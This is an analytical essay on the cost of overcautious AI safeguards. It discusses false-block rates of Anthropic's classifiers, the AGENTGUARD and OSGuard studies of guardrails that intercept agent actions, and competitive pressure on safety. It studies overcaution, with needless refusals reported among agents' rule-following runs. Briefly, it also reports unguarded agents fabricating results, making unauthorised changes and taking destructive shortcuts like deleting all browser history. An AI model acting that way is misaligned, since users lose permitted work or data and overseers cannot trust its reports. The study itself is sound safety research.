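Even the older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic in this version, about a fifth of the 2025 rate, so much of the improvement seems to come from how the developers trained and tuned the classifiers, and less from the new architecture. The final version refuses slightly more traffic than the one before it but uses about an eighth of the compute.

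### Fifty harmless requests for each harmful one

A low false-block rate can still produce far more false blocks than correct ones. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier blocks 0.5 percent of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Even if it catches all 100 harmful requests, about 98 percent of its blocks are false.

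| False-block rate | Harmless requests blocked per harmful request, if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | The same, if 1 in a million is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 5,000 |
| 0.38% | 38 | 3,800 |
| 0.05% | 5 | 500 |

An individual user may find these rates tolerable. Someone who sends 20 ordinary requests a day would get a false block about every ten days at 0.5 percent, and about every 100 days at 0.05 percent.

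Developers count all 5,000 of those blocks as "false positives" because the requests turned out to be harmless. In the bandit game, whether a block is false depends instead on the action's true harm probability, which the simulation supplies. In this example, a request that the classifier blocks has about a 2 percent chance of being harmful, so a guardrail with a 1 percent harm threshold would be right to block it if the classifier's verdict were the only information available.

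An average over all traffic also doesn't show which kinds of requests are falsely blocked. If 1 percent of requests concern biology and all the false blocks are among them, an overall rate of 0.05 percent means that 5 percent of biology requests are falsely blocked.

### Deliberately broad safeguards

The cybersecurity and biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, block far more than the weapons classifier. Anthropic tuned them conservatively and reported at launch that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent above. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering the safeguards, 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 percent of requests.

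When a classifier fires, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. A user whose question is wrongly blocked then loses the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which may be small for a question about a blood test but is larger for specialised work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1, the classifiers fired so consistently during tests of cybersecurity skill that the model performed almost the same as the older Opus 4.8.

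Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it expects to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, which the company blocks to make it less likely that a harmful request slips through. A guardrail with inexact harm estimates needs this kind of allowance, but Anthropic chose the margin's size by judgment, not from a proven limit on the error. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier launch. A further update in June made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

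Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It does not intend to block benign work such as debugging, but it blocks "a large fraction" of the low-risk work that could serve either attack or defence. It also expects to block high-risk work such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Whether such a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and what they have permission to do, which a classifier often cannot determine from the conversation alone. Some legitimate work is therefore lost because the classifier lacks information about the user. Anthropic recovers some of it by vetting people and organisations, then giving them a less restricted version of the model.

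### How much of the biology loss was avoidable?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that most of those blocks would be unnecessary. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, the August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent.

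Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered for harmful content and for research that could be used for good or harm. If that check was right, the first classifier had diverted roughly six requests unnecessarily for every one that met the company's later standard for diversion. Better training removed most of these unnecessary diversions within two months, without Anthropic deciding to accept more dangerous requests.

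The remaining loss mainly affects specialists. Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of requests in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, and does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. Some of these blocks would remain even with a perfect classifier, because the same answer can help develop a medicine or a weapon.

False blocks do not always decline with each new model. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has fewer than Fable 5 had at launch but more than the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is more skilled at cybersecurity. A mistake by a more capable model could do more damage, so the developer has reason to be more cautious even when its classifiers have improved.

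Hiding safeguards can also reduce false blocks, but a user who doesn't know about a block can't report it as a mistake or look for help elsewhere. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it at first hid its safeguards against certain AI development tasks. The company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and have "very few false positives". It later called this the wrong trade-off and made the blocks visible.

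### What tests of needless refusal measure

A language model can refuse a request itself, or a separate classifier can block it. Tests of the model alone don't measure how often the classifier blocks requests. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter classifiers, so its users can get far more refusals than that result suggests.

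To test the whole system on defensive computer security, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations from users of older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's. Real conversations show what users lose better than invented questions do. But the test relies on another model to judge what counts as defensive, and it may count some disguised attacks as false blocks.

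Results also change with the mix of requests. Cunningham and colleagues tuned two of their systems to refuse 0.1 percent of requests in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073 percent and the other 0.038 percent. In a separate comparison, a probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, even though they all had the same refusal rate on WildChat, so that rate would not help a scientist choose between them.

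### Coding agents: useful work lost after a danger is avoided

An agent carries out a series of actions, so one refusal can affect everything that follows. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived 15 safety rules from 461 records of earlier failures and tested them on a coding agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5. One rule forbids the agent from weakening a failed software test unless the task is to correct that test. The agent receives the relevant rules as instructions, and nothing intercepts an action that breaks them.

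The test used 100 new tasks, each with one problematic step among otherwise legitimate work. The step might be an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without. Three reviewers then judged how the rules affected each of the 300 runs that used them.

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Prevented a problem and lost no useful work | 100 |
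| Prevented a problem but lost useful work | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Lost useful work without preventing a problem | 25 |
| Caused a new problem | 7 |

One of the seven runs in the last row also lost useful work, bringing the total to 55, or 18 percent. In 29 of those 55, the agent avoided a real problem but failed to do some legitimate work that it could still have completed. A more accurate danger detector would not have saved that work. Dai and Wang think the main remaining challenge is getting the agent to continue safely after a rule applies.

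The size of the loss depends on how usefulness is measured. The agent finished all the feasible legitimate work in 49 percent of runs without the rules and 42 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Needless refusals rose from zero to 19.3 percent with the rules. But the share of runs in which the agent did all the legitimate work, handled the problematic step correctly and caused no other problem rose from 21.7 to 35 percent, and the average run cost only 2.5 percent more. Many runs without the rules that looked productive also included a problem such as a fabricated result or an unauthorised change.

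The balance would probably be less favourable in ordinary work, because every task in this experiment contained a problem to prevent. If only one task in 100 did, the rules would have about a hundredth as many chances to help, and the experiment doesn't show how often they would cause needless refusals in the other 99. The reviewers could also tell which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgments.

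### Computer agents: good single decisions, little overall benefit

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests guardrails that intercept the actions of agents operating a desktop computer. Before each action, the guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as either unrelated to the task or unsafe.

The first test used 324 human-labelled actions. The most accurate guardrail, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9 percent of them correctly. The table shows how many of 49 acceptable actions from ordinary tasks each guardrail wrongly blocked, and roughly what share of all 128 unsafe actions it recognised as unsafe. Some of these figures were converted from the published scores. DeAction is a guardrail from earlier research.

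| Guardrail | Acceptable actions falsely blocked | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0% | 69% |
| DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 48% |

The second column leaves out unsafe actions that a guardrail stopped but labeled as unrelated. The published scores imply that DeAction stopped more than half of the unsafe actions this way, so it gave far more protection than its 21 percent suggests.

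Even with those blocks counted, guardrails that falsely blocked more actions did not reliably stop more unsafe ones. GPT-5.1 falsely blocked 12 percent of the acceptable actions and still let through at least 20 of the 128 unsafe ones. Gemini falsely blocked none and let through at most 18. A designer can therefore sometimes reduce both kinds of error by using a better model, and has to trade one against the other only when choosing among the best guardrails available.

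As in the earlier ten-step example, false blocks add up over a task. If each step has a 12 percent chance of being falsely blocked, the chance of getting through ten steps without a false block is only about 28 percent. The OSGuard guardrails reduce this problem by giving the agent a reason for each block and letting it propose up to two alternatives before the run ends.

The second test had 45 complete tasks with hidden hazards. In one, a user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser, and the agent can delete just the YouTube entries or take the quicker route of deleting all the browsing history. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the Gemini guardrail, it again completed 28 safely, while 15 ended unsafely and two stopped early.

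The total stayed at 28 because one gain offset one loss. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had previously succeeded. With so few changes, the test can't establish a reliable ratio of benefit to loss. It does show that a low false-block rate on single actions is not evidence that a guardrail is useful, because this one had a low rate and still left most of the unsafe runs unchanged.

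Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also count blocking some harmless actions as correct. Of the 324 actions, 116 were off-task but created no material risk, and the guardrail was supposed to block them. A guardrail that limits only the probability of harm should allow them.

### The freezing robot

Robotics has an older example of caution preventing a system from acting. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem". A robot moving through a crowd forecasts where each person will go and looks for a path that avoids them all. When the crowd is dense enough, every path appears unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

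The problem gets worse as a planner looks further ahead, because uncertainty grows. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide, and each takes up half a metre. The planner allows for an error of 20 centimetres to either side of each person for every second it looks ahead. One second ahead, the two people block at most 1.8 metres. Five seconds ahead, each could block 2.5 metres, and together they could fill the corridor. The planner finds no permitted path, although both people would probably walk past without difficulty.

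More accurate forecasts would help in this corridor, but Trautman and Krause argued that they are not enough in a dense crowd. People walking shoulder to shoulder may leave no gap, even if the robot knows exactly where each of them intends to go. Pedestrians get through such crowds because others make room for them. A planner that forecasts people's movements as if the robot weren't there ignores this and overestimates the risk of moving forward.

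Their solution was to forecast the robot's and people's movements together, including how each would adjust to the others. Trautman and colleagues later tested this approach in 488 runs through a university cafeteria. The best cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. The more realistic model made the robot both more useful and safer here.

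A worst-case rule could make the robot freeze again. Most people step aside for a robot, but someone looking at a phone may not. If the retained set includes a theory in which the nearest pedestrian won't move, the robot has to plan for that theory even after it has learned how people usually behave. The conformal planner described earlier avoids this by adjusting its caution to how close people actually come, but it limits only the average rate of harm.

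### Why no guardrail can be perfect for every policy

Better classifiers can reduce both false blocks and missed dangers, but for some policies no program can eliminate both. Amer, Kinczel and Long proved this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026) for a language model that can produce any finite string of symbols. A perfect guard would block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one, so it exists only if some algorithm can decide for every string whether the policy forbids it.

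No algorithm can be a perfect guard. Suppose a policy forbids any program that would ever delete a hospital's records. Someone could take any computation and write a program that runs it and then deletes the records if it finishes. To judge all such programs correctly, the guard would have to determine whether any given computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

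Under such a policy, any guard must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it were wrong about only finitely many outputs, a programmer could make it perfect by adding a list of exceptions. So any guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

The proof doesn't establish how often those mistakes happen, since an infinite set of outputs may consist only of very rare ones. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any target rate, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and blocks permitted outputs less often than the target. This guard passes only a finite list of common permitted outputs. However, no single algorithm can produce the right list in every case.

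Real systems also limit the length of their outputs, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle. If the guard has to be a list, this is little practical help, because an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. The proof doesn't show whether a particular system has a perfect guard short enough to use.

Checking actions can be easier than checking text. If the policy lists the forbidden actions, a monitor that can see and stop every action can enforce it perfectly. The monitor could stop the command that deletes the hospital's records without predicting whether the program would ever reach that command. This fails when each action is ordinary and the harm comes later, for example from the contents of a file that another program will run.

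Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, under specified conditions of use, for policies defined by meaning or effect. A pessimistic harm bound already tolerates some error, through the harm threshold C and the failure probability δ, so the proof does not rule out such a bound. A guardrail that blocks more can also leave people less safe because, as Amer and colleagues caution, a blocked output may contain a warning or remedy that someone needed.

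## Would a system that pays this cost be adopted?

A guardrail protects people only if developers install it and users don't switch to something else. Critics of very cautious designs doubt that this will happen, because strong caution blocks valuable work. They expect users to prefer less cautious systems and developers to relax their guardrails to keep those users, which would leave the safe design unused where people most need it.

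*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) is an interview with Bengio about Scientist AI, a system LawZero is developing to estimate how likely statements are to be true. A reader commenting as Linch replied that by default "Scientist AI won't be competitive". Linch worries less about what such a system knows than about what it gets done. An army whose AI fires the gun itself has an advantage over one whose AI answers questions about where to aim. Similarly, a business with an excellent AI adviser might struggle against one staffed entirely by AI agents. If a guardrail keeps stopping an agent to ask a person for a decision, the agent is again acting as an adviser.

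### When is a guardrail worth its cost?

Suppose a good action brings a benefit b, a share h of proposed actions cause harm, and each harmful action does damage D. A guardrail stops a share r of the harmful actions and falsely blocks a share f of the good ones. Compared with running the same system unguarded, the guardrail pays if

r × h × D > f × (1 − h) × b

The left side is the damage prevented per proposed action, and the right side is the benefit lost.

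The figures in these two examples are invented. A coding assistant saves $2 of a programmer's time with each good action, and one action in 10,000 breaks something that costs $500 to repair. An agent that adjusts a regional electricity grid saves $100 with each good action, and one action in 100,000 causes a blackout that costs $1 billion. In both cases the guardrail stops 80 percent of harmful actions.

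| | Coding assistant | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented per proposed action | $0.04 | $8,000 |
| Benefit lost per proposed action if the guardrail blocks everything | $2 | $100 |
| Highest false-block rate at which the guardrail pays | 2% | 100% |

The coding assistant can be only slightly cautious. Some of the guardrails tested on desktop agents would meet the 2 percent limit, but a worst-case rule that blocked nine in ten acceptable actions, as in the bandit game, would far exceed it.

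For the grid agent, even a guardrail that blocks everything is better than none, because the unguarded agent does an average of $10,000 of damage for every $100 it saves. No sensible grid company would run it unguarded, so the realistic alternative is to have no agent. By that comparison, stopping 80 percent of harms is not nearly enough, since the remaining 20 percent would still cost $2,000 per action. The guarded agent is worth having only if

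(1 − f) × (1 − h) × b > (1 − r) × h × D

When failures are expensive enough, a very cautious guardrail can be the only kind worth buying. A guardrail that stops 99.95 percent of harms but falsely blocks 90 percent of good actions leaves the company about $5 better off per proposed action, while one that stops 95 percent of harms and never blocks a good action leaves it $400 worse off.

The value of b also depends on what happens after a block. A weaker model may answer instead, as with Anthropic's classifiers. If it provides four fifths of the benefit, each false block of the coding assistant costs only $0.40, and the highest acceptable false-block rate rises from 2 percent to 10 percent.

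### When the developer pays for only part of the damage

These calculations include everyone's losses, but the developer usually decides how cautious the guardrail is. If the developer bears only a tenth of the damage and still loses the full benefit of each blocked action, the highest false-block rate it will accept falls to a tenth of what it would be if it bore all the damage.

| Share of the damage that the developer bears | Coding assistant: highest acceptable false-block rate | Grid agent: highest acceptable false-block rate |
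|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.0002% | 0.8% |

If the developer bears 0.1 percent of the harm, it gains about $90 per action from the unguarded grid agent, while society as a whole loses about $9,900.

Making developers legally liable for harm would make them bear more of its cost, but only up to what they can pay. A company with $50 million in assets can pay at most 5 percent of the cost of a $1 billion blackout, whatever a court orders. Liability therefore works least well for the largest disasters, which pessimistic harm bounds are meant to prevent.

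Competition lowers the acceptable rate further because frustrated customers may leave. Suppose one false block in 100 drives away a customer worth $2,000 to the developer of the coding assistant. Each false block then costs an average of $22 instead of $2. Even a developer that bears all the damage would accept a false-block rate of only about 0.18 percent.

### Races and the safety tax

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models this pressure as a race between teams to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winning team's AI avoids disaster is that team's s.

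Each team values its own victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can expect s × (1 − e) by staying behind. To win, it would have to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, and it could then expect to gain the same amount. The follower stays behind only if s is at most Δ/e, which is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken.

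With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the enmity is 0.25, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. More teams can also increase the danger, as can better information about rivals.

A guardrail that blocks useful work slows a developer in the same way, so a developer with a small lead has a reason to weaken it. But the model assumes a single prize for the winner and a single choice of safety level. Real developers sell competing products for years and can adjust their guardrails every month. Any developer's system might cause a disaster, even if that developer is far behind.

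The extra cost or lost performance of a safe system, compared with an unsafe one, is often called a safety tax. Developers usually measure their leads in months, so it helps to convert the tax into a delay. If the usefulness of AI systems doubles every year, a guardrail that removes a share τ of that usefulness puts a system log₂(1/(1 − τ)) years behind an unguarded rival.

| Usefulness lost | Equivalent delay |
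|---|---|
| 8% | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 4 months |
| 50% | 1 year |
| 90% | 3.3 years |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By this conversion, a developer with a three-month lead could give up about 16 percent of its system's usefulness and still match its closest rival. This assumes that the loss is spread evenly over all tasks. If a guardrail always blocks a particular task, a more capable model doesn't help customers who need that task done.

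Both models treat safety only as a disadvantage, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits and customers, and rivals copy the practices. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Amodei has a stake in this account, and it mostly concerns recruitment. Customers may like the idea of a strict guardrail but still leave when it blocks their work.

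### Could an honest predictor compete?

Bengio replies to the critics that the safe design need not be less capable or more expensive. LawZero would keep the usual kinds of neural network and most of the training data, but change what the network learns to do. In the training data, LawZero would distinguish what people said from facts the system can rely on, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements. The system would then learn to explain what people say instead of imitating it. For example, if many people say that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they are mistaken.

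Bengio originally proposed only a predictor, which was open to Linch's objection that the world wants agents. In the 2026 interview, Bengio argues that the same predictor can be used to choose actions. A program would use it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose what to do based on those estimates. Bengio expects such an agent to handle unfamiliar situations better than current models because it would have learned more about cause and effect.

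LawZero has not yet shown this at scale. It plans to train small models with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to adapt existing open models. This would lose the mathematical guarantees but could quickly show whether honesty reduces capability. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that companies would ignore a method that produced more capable systems. Bengio answered that the mathematics was not yet public, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods.

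Even if Bengio is right about capability, a strict harm threshold could still block many good actions, especially untried ones. An agent that considers many actions would lose less usefulness than one that stops at the first refusal, because it could choose the best action that passes. But it would also tend to pick actions whose danger the predictor has underestimated.

Critics also argue that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million and needed billions for a frontier-scale model. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million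 backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). This is a large increase, but still far less than the cost of a frontier model.

LawZero may not need a frontier model at first. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI will first act as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. A guardrail doesn't have to write software or run a business as well as the agent it checks, but it does have to predict what the agent's actions would cause. For a much more capable agent, that could be nearly as hard as planning the actions.

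Public funding pays for developing the guardrail but does not compensate a company whose customers leave because of false blocks, so the company still needs a reason to install it.

### Starting where failures are expensive

A cautious system could start in settings where the break-even condition favours it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the British programme on gatekeepers, originally planned to do this and sought teams to apply guarded AI to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Ammann estimates that the benefits in such fields could reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and argues that people currently forgo useful applications of AI because they don't trust it. In those fields, the main alternative to the guarded system is no AI, as in the grid example.

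Industry showed some interest. One funded team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and ARIA reports that the team is now working with industrial partners. But the programme changed direction before it could test a gatekeeper across these fields.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme first cancelled an £18 million award for developing the machine learning that its gatekeepers would need. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected. He now expected many of the necessary capabilities to appear soon without a dedicated team, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won the award.

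The agency then dropped the planned second round of projects in fields such as energy, which were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan depended partly on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but the agency concluded that they had made it available. A gatekeeper on a grid company's own agent does little to stop an outsider from attacking the grid with a different AI.

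ARIA's £59 million programme, due to end in 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. It invites teams to use AI to write critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. Such proofs suit software because its behaviour is much easier to model completely than that of a hospital or an economy, so a pessimistic bound has fewer rival theories to account for.

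This history supports the critics' point about speed more than their point about caution. The agency did not give overcautious gatekeepers as a reason for either change.

### Rules that bind every competitor

If every developer must use an equally strict guardrail, none of them loses customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio compares the present situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company or country gains by taking less care over safety, although all would be better off if nobody did. He proposes that countries, starting with a coalition of democracies, agree to develop advanced AI safely and share the benefits.

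Amodei wants the American government to be able to block releases, and even internal training or use, when a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. National rules would still leave foreign rivals free to be less careful. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

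A common rule also does not restore the work that the guardrail blocks. If a worst-case rule halved the usefulness of every system, users would lose half the benefit even though no developer would be at a disadvantage. Governments would probably agree more readily on a guardrail that blocks 2 percent of good actions than on one that blocks 90 percent.

An honest system doesn't guarantee cautious decisions either. In the comments on Bengio's interview, Michael Dickens predicts that only a few people would ask a slightly superhuman Scientist AI whether their plan for building superintelligence was safe. He expects many others to ask it how to build superintelligence, and some to go ahead even if told their plan was unsafe, because they feared being overtaken by someone reckless. Dickens therefore considers Scientist AI more promising if a global ban on superintelligence comes first.

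### Is overcaution a graceful failure?

Cohen argues in *Safety cases for Pessimism* that overcaution is a graceful failure. This is a good reason for a single operator to start with a strict guardrail and relax it later, but across a market, the result of overcaution depends on what disappointed users do.

Making a guardrail stricter can lead to more harm overall if it drives users to unguarded rivals. As an example with invented figures, suppose a strict guardrail stops 95 percent of harmful actions, but its false blocks drive away 40 percent of users. If all users are equally likely to cause harm, it prevents 57 percent of the total. A more permissive guardrail that stops 80 percent of harmful actions and keeps 95 percent of its users prevents 76 percent.

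The failure does less harm if disappointed users go back to doing the work themselves, because unguarded systems then gain no users. Cohen's argument is therefore strongest where unguarded AI is unavailable or illegal, and the critics' argument is strongest where users can easily switch to it.

### A developer accepts a delay

In November 2026 Anthropic gave up some speed for safety by delaying the initial training (pretraining) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

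In a separate decision, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The company also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

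Investors did not seem alarmed by the pause. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, which could prove a larger sacrifice than the six-week pause.

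The delay probably did little to slow dangerous AI. Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group expects a waiting period between training a model and using it to help develop its successors to help more. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The table gives the group's median estimates, which are highly uncertain.

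| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Even if the full six-week delay was a real sacrifice, it equals a loss of only about 8 percent of usefulness under the earlier conversion. A company that accepts such a delay might still reject a guardrail that blocks most of what its customers want to do.

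The pause on releases is closer to the choice a developer faces with a pessimistic guardrail. Once a developer has decided not to sell a model without adequate safeguards, it must choose between selling the model with the guardrail and not selling it at all, as in the grid example. A guardrail that falsely blocks many requests can then still be worth installing. Anthropic made that choice when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.
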